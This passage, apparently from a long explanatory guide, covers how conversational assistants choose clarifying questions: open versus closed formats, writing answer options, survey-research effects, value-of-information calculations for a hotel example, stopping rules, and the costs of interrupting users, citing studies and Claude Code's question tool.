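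Stronger models also improved when they had to ask open questions. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 64.1% to 98.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may choose open questions more readily. Two human volunteers who were new to the game won 88.8% of their games with no special rules.

A hidden object is easier to identify through questions than a preference is. The model answering the questions knows what an abacus is made of and will describe it fully as often as needed, but a person planning a weekend away may give an answer as vague as "somewhere nice".

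### What a reply costs the user

Real people often write very little. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that have to find a particular object in a home, such as one cabinet among several. Twenty people saw a picture of the object and answered the robot's questions, sometimes by typing and sometimes with buttons for "yes", "no" and "don't know". The median reply took 9.25 seconds by typing and 2.69 seconds with the buttons, and all 20 people preferred the buttons. Of the typed replies, 89.1% contained three words or fewer, though the study was in Korean and the count might differ in English. In the same project, a language model playing the user wrote whole paragraphs, which suggests that tests like GuessingGame overstate what an open question would get from a person.

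Kwon and colleagues also found that short answers can be enough if the system chooses its questions well. Their robot first looked around for several candidates, then asked about a feature that only some of them had, such as a television on top. In simulated homes it reached the right object 23.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a robot that gathered candidates in the same way but asked open questions about each. (Most of the failures happened because the robot never found the object at all, before it asked anything.)

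The yes-or-no robot's advantage almost disappeared when the answers were unreliable. When each answer had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, it succeeded 17.1% of the time and the open-question robot 16.9%. A wrong "no" made the robot permanently discard the right object, whereas a longer reply with one wrong detail still contained correct ones. "Don't know" did much less harm than a wrong answer, which is a good reason to include a button for it.

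Describing preferences in open text can be faster than naming examples. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked 153 people to describe the films they liked and then to name five of them. The description took a median of 67 seconds, and finding five titles took 174. A language model then used either the description or the titles to rank films for each person. On films chosen without regard to the person's tastes, it scored 0.650 from descriptions and 0.636 from titles, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That difference is well within the margin of error. Using both together did not improve the rankings, and neither did adding what people disliked.

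Naming five films from memory is harder than judging one that a system suggests, so this result does not count against examples in general. People can often recognise what they like without being able to describe it. For this reason, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) collected preferences about app screens by showing 20 people pairs of designs and asking which they preferred. Comparisons were also expected to take less mental effort than ratings. Each person still spent between two and a half and four hours on 600 pairs, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds a pair. Choosing between two examples can therefore take longer than typing a short reply, because the user has to look at both.

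### Attributes, examples and uses

Older recommender systems mostly asked about attributes or items. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes an early system from 2016 that asked only two questions and improved its recommendations by 25% over one that asked none. But an attribute question such as "How many gears should the bike have?" assumes that the user knows something about bicycles, and many buyers don't. Asking about items one by one is slow when there are thousands. A rejection is also hard to interpret, since a guest who turns down the Mill House may object to the walk, the price or the look of the rooms.

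Kostric, Balog and Radlinski (2021), in *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions*, proposed asking how the user will use an item instead of which attributes it should have. A person may know that they want to cycle to work without knowing how thick the tyres should be. The system then has to translate the use into attributes, which it can do with customer reviews. For example, one reviewer wrote that a bike's fat tyres were perfect for "conquering tough terrain". The system can use this to ask "Would you like a bike that is great for conquering tough terrain?" and recommend fat tyres if the answer is "yes".

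Kostric and colleagues built such questions from Amazon reviews. In 12 product categories, they found 1,115 sentences that mentioned a feature and contained "for" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". Paid workers turned 838 of them into questions and rejected the rest as too vague, and a language model trained on the results learned to do the same. The best version recognised whether a sentence was usable 88% of the time. A current model could write these questions without special training. No shoppers answered the questions, so the study left open whether asking them leads to better recommendations.

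In GuessingGame, attribute questions worked better than questions about function, but this result may not apply to shopping. When LLaMA could ask about only one subject, apart from direct guesses, it won 35.8% of games with attribute questions, 31.0% with questions about function and 18.4% with questions about location. Most objects have only one or two uses to ask about, and the model being questioned could answer any question about attributes. Shoppers usually have a clear idea of what the product is for but only a vague one of its specifications.

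The best thing to ask about may also change during a conversation. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people eight scenarios in which a user's wishes ranged from vague to specific. For each scenario, participants chose between a response that asked about attributes and one that asked about items. They mostly chose attribute questions when the wishes were vague, but item questions became more popular as the wishes became clearer, and eventually overtook attribute questions. Only 21% of participants considered attribute questions effective in every situation, and 25% considered item questions so.

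Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern when paid annotators worked through recorded conversations about films. In one conversation, the assistant could sensibly start by asking what kinds of film the user usually enjoys. Once the user has asked for something lighthearted and mentioned the vampire comedy *What We Do in the Shadows*, the assistant can ask whether they would prefer that or *Jojo Rabbit*. Across 2,063 points where a question seemed appropriate, the annotators favoured asking about attributes in 24% of cases, items in 29% and a mixture of the two in 47%. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.531, where 1 is perfect.

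This is compatible with the bicycle example. Almost everyone can answer a question about film genres, so attribute questions are a comfortable way to begin there, but they would be a poor way to begin with a first-time bicycle buyer. In the film example, the early question is also open and the later one offers two choices, so people may partly be responding to the form of the question.

It is less certain that switching between kinds of question improves the final recommendation. Xia and colleagues trained a system to choose the kind of question at each turn, with separate modules for asking and recommending. It recommended films more accurately than the other systems they tried. But a version without the separate modules did slightly better, with 33.5% of the right films in its top ten, compared with 31.4% for the full system. The full system was better at telling which of two responses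 people would like. The study is therefore stronger evidence about which questions people want than about which are most informative.

### Matching the question to what the assistant knows

*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) explains that survey researchers have long used open questions when they don't know the range of possible answers. They also use them when a full list would be too long to read, as with occupations. An assistant is in much the same position when a new user makes a short request. An open question about the user's plans works particularly well at this stage, because most people know why they are going away for the weekend even if they have never thought about what they want from a hotel. Even a reply as short as "walking the dog" can be very informative.

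Yes-or-no questions are a better choice once the assistant has a short list of possibilities that it trusts. If the hotel guest has one of the four priorities in the original belief, asking about quiet, then a central location, then price identifies it in 1.9 questions on average. At the speeds Kwon and colleagues measured, that takes about 5 seconds, compared with 9 for one typed reply. If the guest cares most about the dog, the same questions take 8 seconds and lead to the wrong hotel. Questions about preferences probably take longer to answer than questions about a picture, so only the comparison between these times matters here. A text box beside the buttons would let the guest mention the dog without slowing other guests much, and the GATE participants made good use of that freedom.

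Whether to ask about attributes depends on how much the user knows. *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025) notes that people who know little about a subject may struggle with such questions. An experienced traveller can say that the hotel must be within ten minutes of the station, which rules out most of the list. Someone who has never visited the city would find it easier to say that they have tickets for the theatre and let the assistant work out the distance.

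Examples are most useful near the end, when only a few good hotels remain and the differences between them are hard to put into words. They can also help earlier if the user keeps giving vague answers, as long as the assistant asks what was wrong with the examples they reject.

An assistant can also mix kinds of question without fixing an order in advance. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that keeps a single belief about the user and updates it with every reply, whatever its form. For a choice between two options, it uses much the same formula as OPEN, with an added setting for how inconsistent people's choices are. If one hotel is worth half a point more to the user than the other, the formula predicts they will pick it 73% of the time. Free text, including the opening request, also updates the belief, according to how well it fits each possible user. The system uses a separate kind of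 question to ask about firm rules, such as never accepting a shared bathroom, which a set of weights cannot express. Because every reply updates the same belief, the system can compare different kinds of question by their expected information gain.

That comparison still leaves out the user's effort. An open question expected to yield 1.5 bits may take three times as long to answer as a yes-or-no question expected to yield 1 bit. Boutilier's formula can account for this through its cost term, c(q), which can be set higher for questions that require typing. The agent might then show two buttons to a user on a phone in a taxi and ask an open question of someone planning a honeymoon at a desk.

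## Deciding which answers to offer

An assistant that shows buttons has to decide which answers to put on them. For the weekend hotel, it might ask "What matters most to you?" and offer quiet, a central location, a low price and facilities for a child. The list saves the user from composing a reply and may bring up something they would not have thought to mention. The reply is also easy to interpret, because each option corresponds to one entry in the assistant's belief. But users whose real answer is missing have to skip the question or settle for another option, and the assistant can't tell when an option was chosen only for lack of a better one.

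When none of the offered answers fits, most people probably settle for one anyway. Survey respondents skip closed questions less often than open ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. That is an advantage when the list is good, but with a bad list the assistant collects plenty of answers and some of them are wrong.

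### When an option is missing

If every guest answers correctly, the four-option question identifies their priority and yields all 1.85 bits of the assistant's uncertainty. Now suppose the designer wants a shorter list and removes facilities for a child, the least common priority. One guest in ten no longer has a true answer to give. If these guests pick one of the other three options at random, the replies have probabilities of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, and the formula for information gain gives

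H(answer) − average of H(answer | u) = 1.54 − 0.1 × 1.58 = 1.38 bits

The 1.58 bits is the entropy of a random choice among three options, and only one guest in ten chooses at random. Removing the option that 10% of guests wanted loses a quarter of the information, and those guests end up with the wrong hotel.

This calculation assumes that the assistant accounts for what it left off the list. After the reply "quiet", it would assign a probability of 0.92 to quiet and 0.08 to a child's facilities. An assistant that treated its three options as covering everyone would be certain after any reply. It would calculate that the question provides 1.53 bits of information and have no reason to ask anything else.

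Guests may not pick at random. If all the parents chose "low price" because family trips are expensive, the question would yield 1.57 bits, and one in three of the guests who chose "low price" would really want facilities for a child. An assistant that knew about this habit could ask those guests one more question, but it could not learn about the habit from the replies alone.

A "something else" option restores the full 1.85 bits if every parent uses it. In this example it could only mean facilities for a child, but in real life it might also mean the dog, so the option needs a text box or a follow-up question. If only half the parents used it and the others picked at random, the question would yield 1.57 bits and one guest in twenty would get the wrong hotel. The option's value therefore depends on how many people will use it when they should, and survey experiments give some reason to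 worry that too few will.

### Open and closed versions of the same question

Survey researchers can measure the effect of a list by asking comparable groups of people the same question with and without one. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most in deciding how they voted. In the closed version, the interviewer read out five issues in random order, and people could still name a different one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the results:

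| Answer | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue that was not among the five | 8% | 43% |

If the two groups had similar views, about four in five of the people who would have named an unlisted issue in their own words chose a listed one instead. If parents looking for a hotel behaved the same way, and only a fifth of them used "something else", the question would yield 1.45 bits, not much more than without that option. This estimate is probably too low for an assistant, because the voters had to volunteer another issue without a prompt, and more of them might have done so if they had been shown a button for it.

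The list may have helped some of the people who switched give a better answer. Without it, a voter who cared about several issues might have named the first that came to mind, and hearing "the economy" could have reminded them of the one that mattered more. Others may have taken the list as a hint about the kind of answer the interviewer wanted, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

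An older experiment, by Schuman and Presser in 1979, asked what people would most prefer in a job. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that all but 1% of answers to the closed version fell within its five options, while nearly 60% of answers to the open version fell outside them. These were the largest differences:

| Answer | Closed version | Open version |
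|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment (coded as "stimulating work" in the open version) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | not listed | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not listed | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not listed | 14.9% |

High income and job security were about equally popular in both versions, so a list doesn't distort every answer. Much of the support for "accomplishment" may have come from people who would have said they wanted to enjoy their work but found nothing closer on the list.

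Schuman and Presser tried to improve their list of options by rebuilding it from answers to the open version of the question, while keeping options that mattered to the theory behind it. In two more experiments, the new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed versions still produced different shares for the options they had in common.

Lists can also create differences between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words. A booking service that estimates its prior from the buttons earlier guests pressed could pick up such a difference and apply it to the next guest.

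These results don't prove that the open answers were the true ones. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. Kalton and Schuman point out that there is no independent record of someone's opinion to check an answer against, so an experiment like this can show that the form of the question matters but not which form is right. An assistant has an advantage over a pollster because it can find out whether the user likes the hotel.

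### Forced options, a text box and open questions

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used recent language models to compare these formats. The task was to turn a business problem, such as planning delivery routes, into a mathematical one that a computer can solve. Each of the 100 briefs left out one to five requirements that could change the mathematics, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot or whether a factory may deliver late. Some of these gaps are closer to missing facts than to missing preferences, but the problem of writing good options is the same.

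The model could ask questions until it declared itself ready to start. Another language model played the client and answered from the full description, without volunteering anything. Ge and colleagues counted a run as a success if the model had specifically asked about, or checked its assumption on, every important missing requirement. With DeepSeek V4 Pro asking, the results were:

| Format | Successful runs | Questions per run |
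|---|---|---|
| Three options, and the client must pick the closest | 44.7% | 2.4 |
| Three options and a fourth for free text | 50.6% | 2.4 |
| Open questions | 47.2% | 3.2 |

In the version with a free-text option, the client used that option in 132 of the 1,129 choices that Ge and colleagues checked. A capable model therefore failed to include the right answer among its three options about one time in nine, even though it had read the brief and chosen the question itself.

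Ge and colleagues warn that this rate does not measure how much the free-text option helped, because a different reply early on leads to different questions later. The scoring may also understate the harm of forcing a choice, since a model could get credit for asking the right question even if the client then had to pick a wrong answer.

The other three models did no better with options plus free text than with open questions. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 58.3% of runs with either format. With options plus free text, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 43.4% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 44.9%, while both scored between 49% and 50% with open questions. These gaps are only a few points on fewer than 100 briefs, so part of them may be chance.

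All four models asked fewer questions when they had to write options, which complicates the comparison. They may have missed requirements because they stopped sooner, not because the options lost information. Ge and colleagues' own method, InterOPT, keeps a running list of what is still unclear and ties each question to an item on it. Tracking these gaps and continuing to ask made more difference than the question format did. With options plus free text, InterOPT raised DeepSeek's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but it asked ten questions per run. With open questions, it asked about five and succeeded 53.8% of the time.

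The clients in this study were simulated, and they used the free-text option all 132 times that none of the three options fitted. Most of Pew's voters did not give their own answer when the listed ones didn't fit. Typing is also no harder than choosing for a simulated client, which removes one of the main reasons for offering options. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how often models write incomplete lists, but weaker evidence about which format suits people.

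### Options in a study with people

Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, tested options on 50 people who imagined they were about to meet a designer about their organisation's visual identity. The title comes from an architect they interviewed. A graphic designer described clients who say "We make steel, just make something cool" and promise complete creative freedom they don't really mean to give.

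Each participant answered up to 17 questions in one of four versions of a web tool. Two versions looked like an ordinary questionnaire, and in the other two a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini asked the questions. One version of each kind took only typed answers, and the other added options, such as a choice between two opposite adjectives or a set of images. In the chatbot version with options, the model wrote them based on earlier replies. People could always type an answer instead.

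A researcher rated the clarity of each answer from 0 to 2 without knowing which version it came from. With the chatbot, answers were 0.36 points clearer when people had options. Without the chatbot, options made almost no difference, about 0.06 points based on the other differences Paludan and colleagues report. Answers in the versions with options were also 63 characters longer on average.

This is limited evidence, because the top score for clarity went to complete sentences with no significant grammatical mistakes. A person who clicks on an option written by a language model will get a high score for the model's grammar, and perhaps a longer answer too. Paludan and colleagues also rated how specific and relevant the answers were, and reported no significant differences. Participants felt about equally well prepared for the meeting in all four versions.

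People noticed a loss of control. They rated the tool as significantly less dependable when it had options, and also when it had the chatbot. One participant who had both found it "a bit too closed and mechanical", especially when the options didn't fit. This participant liked having a button for describing something in their own words, but would have preferred a text field that was open from the start, because pressing the button meant waiting for the chatbot. Placing free text one click away may deter people in a hurry from using it.

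The designers, however, did not want to interpret a single adjective with no explanation. Some also feared that clients would accept the AI's suggestions too readily, which is a risk because offering options can change a client's preferences as well as record them.

### "No preference" and "it depends"

"Something else" is for users whose answer is missing from the list. Other users may have no preference, and they need a separate option such as "It doesn't matter." That would be the honest reply to most questions if real people care about as few features of a result as Bose and colleagues' simulated users did.

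Suppose the assistant asks which matters more, quiet or a central location, and offers only those two options. The 30% of guests who care most about price or facilities for children have to choose at random, so the question yields 0.69 bits. Adding "neither" raises the yield to 1.57 bits, because the assistant learns more from a guest who declines to choose than from one who picks at random.

Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have heard of. When the question did not mention the possibility of having no opinion, 30% of people gave an opinion anyway. Mentioning it reduced the share to 10% or less. Offering a middle position similarly increased the share of neutral answers by 10% to 49% in two series of experiments.

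That range also shows the risk. A neutral answer can attract people with a mild preference, and the assistant then loses information it could have used. In some of those experiments, the neutral answers came proportionally from people on both sides, so the balance of opinion stayed the same, but in two others the balance changed.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a related experiment on 24 language models instead of people. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values by how often the model chose each one. This ranking was the model's stated preference. They then ranked the same values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave its revealed preference. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

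In one version, the models had to pick a side every time. In another, they could answer that the two were equal or that it depends, and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. Allowing neutral answers only to the stated questions made the rankings agree much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the neutral option removing nearly random choices, which forced answers had mixed with real priorities.

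Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, which left too few choices to build a ranking from. A neutral option improved the measurement only when enough non-neutral answers remained.

Language models may say "it depends" for very different reasons than people do, so these numbers do not predict what hotel guests will do, but the measurement problem carries over. An assistant should not treat a neutral reply as missing data. "No preference" means that the assistant is free to choose and should ask about something else. "It depends" means that the question left out a condition, and the natural response is to ask what it depends on. "I don't know" may mean that the user needs to see some examples. Open questions tend to produce more "I don't know" replies, which *Too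 Open for Opinion?* counts as useful evidence about the limits of what people know.

### Offering the results themselves

An assistant can also list actual hotels and ask which one the user likes best. The list should include a hotel the user would be happy to book now, and the user's choice should help the assistant find a better one if they aren't ready to book. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under very general assumptions, the best list of a given length to recommend is also the best one to ask about, even though a safe list of likely favourites might seem uninformative.

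The proof compares a list's value as a recommendation with its value as a question. The first is the expected score of the hotel the user picks from the list. The second is the expected score of the best hotel, on or off the list, that the assistant could recommend after learning the user's pick. A list's value as a question is therefore never lower than its value as a recommendation.

Any list of hotels can be turned into a new list by replacing each hotel with the one the assistant would recommend if the user picked it. If the assistant shows the new list straight away, users who choose accurately will do at least as well as they would by picking from the old list and taking the assistant's recommendation. The new list is therefore at least as valuable as a set of recommendations as the old list was as a question, so no list is a better question than the best recommendation list.

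If the list in the hotel example has room for two hotels, the best set is one quiet hotel and one central hotel, which contains a match for 70% of guests. A question with two answers can lead to at most two different recommendations, so no such question can lead to a match for more than 70% of guests.

Many recommenders show the hotels with the highest individual scores. If the town has several quiet hotels, each has an expected score of 0.4, higher than any other hotel, so the top two are both quiet. That list suits 40% of guests, and the assistant learns nothing about a guest's priority from their choice between the two. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, object to such lists for the same reason. They want options that suit different users, and options that look different may not do that. For example, a quiet hotel with a pool and a quiet hotel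 without one might both appeal to the same guest.

The result also greatly reduces computation. In a test with 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while a shortcut called query iteration took 0.05 seconds. Query iteration starts with any list, replaces each item with the best recommendation for a user who picked that item, and repeats this until the list stops changing. The final list may not be the best one, but in simulations it came close.

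The theorem still holds, with minor changes, if users sometimes make mistakes and pick each wrong item with a small fixed probability. If they are more likely to confuse items they like almost equally, the best recommendation list is still almost as good a question as the best one.

Other limits of the theorem matter more in conversation. It covers only the next question and compares lists only with others of the same length. It leaves out the effort of reading about four hotels, and it gives no reason to add a hotel that takes dogs if the assistant's belief about the user gives no weight to dogs. It also assumes the user's preferences are fixed, although people often construct them while choosing, as Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (2020). The theorem is most useful late in a conversation, when the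 assistant has a reliable belief about what the user wants and real results to show.

### The question tool in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking closed questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes its development. Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but the developers felt that answering them took too long.

The developers first added a list of questions to Claude's tool for presenting a plan. This confused the model, because it had to produce a plan and ask about it at the same time, and the user's answers might contradict the plan. Next, they told Claude to write its questions in a set text format, with the options in brackets, so that the program could turn them into buttons. Claude usually followed the format, but sometimes it added sentences, left out options or dropped the format altogether.

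The third design, AskUserQuestion, is a separate tool that Claude can call at any point. The program shows the questions in a box, and Claude waits for the answers. Anthropic reports that the tool's output worked well and that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool", but gives no figures on whether users got better results.

According to Anthropic's guide for developers building their own applications on Claude, one call can contain one to four questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes both the questions and the options, and can let the user choose more than one option. If the developer turns on previews, Claude can attach a mock-up to options that are easier to judge by eye, such as page layouts. This makes the question more like the lists of results that Viappiani and Boutilier studied.

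A question with four options and one permitted answer can yield at most 2 bits, so a full call of four questions can yield at most 8, enough to tell 256 equally likely profiles apart. A call would rarely yield that much in practice, because the questions arrive together, so later ones can't depend on earlier answers and some may turn out to be irrelevant.

The guide warns developers that Claude's options "won't always cover what users want". It recommends adding an "Other" choice that accepts text and passing the user's own words to Claude, which would learn little from the word "Other" alone. In the guide's example, the user can type a number to pick an option or directly type something else, such as "i don't know". An application can also let the user dismiss the questions and send a general reply, which helps when the user thinks Claude has misunderstood the whole task. These are only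 recommendations, and a developer who ignores them will build something like the forced-choice version in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

### Writing the options

Pollsters often find their options by asking an open question in a small pilot study and turning the most common answers into a list. An assistant can do something similar within one conversation by asking what the weekend is for and basing its options on the reply. The open question should come first, because Pew has found that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions when they answer an open one.

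The options should cover all the reasonable answers without overlapping. "Central" and "near the theatre" do not belong on the same list if the theatre is in the centre. Pew recommends no more than four or five options in most cases, because people struggle to keep more in mind. Longer lists work when people already know their answer and only have to find it, as with the name of a city.

Options should also be equally specific. In January 2002, Pew asked Americans whether domestic or foreign policy should matter more to President Bush, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it, even though the war on terrorism is only one part of foreign policy. A hotel guest choosing between "a good location" and "a silent room facing the garden" may likewise pick the second because its description is more detailed.

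Yes-or-no questions are biased toward yes because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. In an experiment reported by Kalton and Schuman, 59.6% of people agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. When another version said social conditions were more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed, although the two shares should have matched. "Is quiet what matters most?" may therefore get too many yeses. Asking the guest to choose between quiet, a central location and neither avoids the problem.

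Questions about amounts of money need particular care because the starting figure can change the answer. When interviewers asked whether family income was more than $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of people reported $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7% did. An assistant that asks "More than £100 a night?" and then keeps raising the figure could record a much lower budget than one that starts high. It should ask for a figure or show all the price ranges at once.

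The order of the options matters less, but people reading a list are slightly more likely to choose the first item. Pollsters therefore shuffle the options for each person, except on scales that have a natural order, such as prices. Shuffling spreads the error evenly across a large sample, but it doesn't help a guest who pressed the top button without reading the rest. For an expensive booking, the assistant can repeat the choice back in plain words before it pays.

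## Deciding when to ask and when to stop

An assistant should ask a question only if some answer would change what it does next. Otherwise, the question can waste the user's time, even if its options are well chosen and the assistant would learn a lot about the user.

### What an answer is worth

A question's value of information is how much the assistant can expect the answer to improve the final result for the user. To calculate it, the assistant finds the best recommendation after each possible answer a, averages the expected scores according to how likely the answers are, and subtracts the score it expects without asking:

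value = Σ p(a) × (best score after a) − (best score now)

For the weekend hotel, the best guess without asking is a quiet hotel, which scores 0.4. If the assistant asks whether quiet matters most, 40% of guests say "yes" and get a perfect match, which scores 1. The other 60% say "no", and the best guess for them is a central hotel, which scores 0.5. The expected score is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so asking raises it by 0.3.

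| Question | Expected information gain | Expected score after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is quiet what matters most? | 0.97 bits | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it either quiet or facilities for a child? | 1.00 bits | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it facilities for a child? | 0.47 bits | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Asking about facilities for children provides almost half as much information as asking about quiet, but only a third of the value. Nine in ten guests would answer "no", and the assistant would still recommend the quiet hotel to them.

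A question's value also depends on which hotels are available. If one hotel were quiet, central, cheap and good for children, the assistant could recommend it to everyone and score 1. Asking about quiet would still yield 0.97 bits, but its value would be zero because the answer wouldn't improve the recommendation. If the best alternative to the specialised hotels were an all-round hotel that scored 0.7 with every guest, the question about quiet would be worth 0.12 and the even split only 0.05, although the even split is slightly more informative. After a "no" to the even split, the best specialised hotel scores only 0.6, so the assistant would still recommend the all-round one.

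Apart from the time and effort it takes, asking a question can't lower the expected score if the assistant's probabilities are right and it uses the answer well. At worst, the assistant makes the recommendation it would have made anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this well-known result and also shows that expected information gain is a special case of value of information. The two are equal if the score is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's true profile. That score would suit a researcher who wants an accurate description of the user, but not a guest who only wants a good hotel.

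### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to keep asking while the expected benefit of the best question exceeds the burden of asking it, with both measured on the same scale. After a "yes" to the question about quiet, the score is 1, so a second question adds nothing. After a "no", asking about a central location raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.83. If the guest says "no" again, a question about price raises it from 0.67 to 1.

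The questions are therefore worth 0.3, 0.33 and 0.33, so in this example their value does not fall during the conversation. If asking each question reduces the overall value by 0.1, the assistant should continue until it knows the guest's priority, but if the reduction is 0.4, it should recommend the quiet hotel straight away.

If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of the question about quiet falls from 0.3 to 0.23. After a "yes", there is still a 14% chance that the guest cares most about something else, and the entropy is 0.80 bits. However, one more yes-or-no question with the same error rate could not change the recommendation, because quiet would remain the most likely priority even if the answer pointed away from it. A system that keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level might well ask another question here, although the answer would make no difference to the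 guest.

The rule misses questions that are useful only in combination, a weakness Boutilier warned about in 2002. It also depends on the assistant's beliefs, so an assistant that has never considered dogs will see no value in asking about them. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the models often started work before asking about every important requirement.

### What a question costs

The time a user spends answering a question is often worth little compared with a good result. Suppose that the right hotel is worth £60 more to a guest than the wrong one, and that the guest values time at £20 an hour. The question about quiet is then worth £18. The typed replies that Kwon and colleagues timed took about nine seconds, which is 5p of this guest's time. But if the assistant is choosing between bullet points and paragraphs, and avoiding the annoyance of the wrong choice is worth only 5p to the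 user, a question that helps just as often is worth 1.5p, less than the time it takes to type a reply.

An interruption can waste much more time than the user spends answering. If a coding agent stops to ask something while the user is in a meeting, the work may stop for an hour. Even a user at the keyboard has to remember what the agent was doing. Asking related questions together at the start reduces interruptions, though some of those questions may turn out to be unnecessary.

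Some questions take little time but a lot of thought, such as how to divide a budget between the hotel and the rest of the trip. Others ask for personal details that a user may not want to give, such as that money is tight or why they need a ground-floor room. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) suggests that a travel assistant might ask about particular activities instead of the user's finances. This is more tactful, but the assistant may still infer the budget from the answers.

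These costs are hard to combine into one number. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the limit has a cost of 0, and the cost of longer messages rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 50 words, a 75-word reply has a cost of 0.5. The limit is easy for a user to set, but the formula assigns no cost to short questions, however many the agent asks, so it leaves out interruption.

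How readily an agent should ask questions probably differs between users too. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could adapt to these differences. It defined 31 settings for how a user likes to work with an agent, covering, for example, how often the agent should ask for confirmation and how quickly it should proceed. A language model played each user and was told to show its assigned setting through its behaviour without ever stating it. Four agents did the same tasks with and without a sample of earlier conversation that contained clues to the setting.

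With the sample, the average rating for matching the user's preferred way of working rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 3.14 to 4.15, but Kimi K2 only from 3.32 to 3.46. The same four models did the rating, although five volunteers who rated 20 of the conversations broadly agreed with them. The experiment shows that agents can pick up such preferences from past behaviour, but because Li and colleagues assigned the settings, it does not show how much real people differ or how many of them dislike being asked.

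### Users with unusual tastes

A stopping rule that works well on average can fail the users who most need a question. Park and colleagues study this with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two types with opposite tastes, but has a probability p of departing from their type on each preference. The assistant knows how common the types are and how often people depart from them. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's score is

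U = n − k − B

A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

An assistant is planning ten outings for a tourist, each to a museum or a restaurant. Half of all tourists are museum-lovers and half are restaurant-lovers, but each departs from their type on 10% of outings. The assistant starts with 10 points and loses one for each question it asks and each outing it gets wrong. Without asking, it gets five outings right on average and scores 5. If it asks about one outing, it can guess the tourist's type with 90% accuracy and each of the other nine outings with 82% accuracy, for an average score of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question lowers the score to 6.56. If the two answers agree, the assistant is more confident about the type, but if they conflict it is back to an even guess, so its average accuracy on the remaining outings is still 82%. One question is therefore best. If tourists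 depart from their type almost half the time, the assistant learns little about the other outings from an answer about one, and it should not ask.

Now suppose that 90% of tourists are museum-lovers. An assistant that asks nothing and plans ten museum visits scores 8.2 on average, while one that asks about a single outing still scores 7.38. Someone who answers "restaurant" is as likely to be a museum-lover making an exception as a restaurant-lover, so the answer doesn't help enough to justify asking. Asking nothing is best on average, but it gets nine outings in ten right for museum-lovers and only one in ten for restaurant-lovers. With many more preferences to guess, a question can become worthwhile again because its answer helps with all of them.

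Park and colleagues then give more weight to users with low scores. They replace the average score with the average of U^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where U is a user's score and γ measures how much the designer dislikes inequality. When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As γ increases, low scores matter more, and the assistant may hedge by planning some outings of each kind. When people rarely depart from their type, the best number of questions rises with γ and then falls back to zero. The worst-off user is one for whom every guess is wrong, and questions can't help that user because each one lowers the score by as much as the mistake it prevents.

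The result changes when a question carries a smaller penalty than a mistake. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as the ones they liked. The penalty was 1 for a wrong guess and 0.3 for a question, and four questions gave the best average score. With γ at 5, nine questions were best, and with γ at 10, asking about all ten kinds was best.

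The average score did not start to rise until the third question, so an agent that looked only one question ahead would never have asked the first one.

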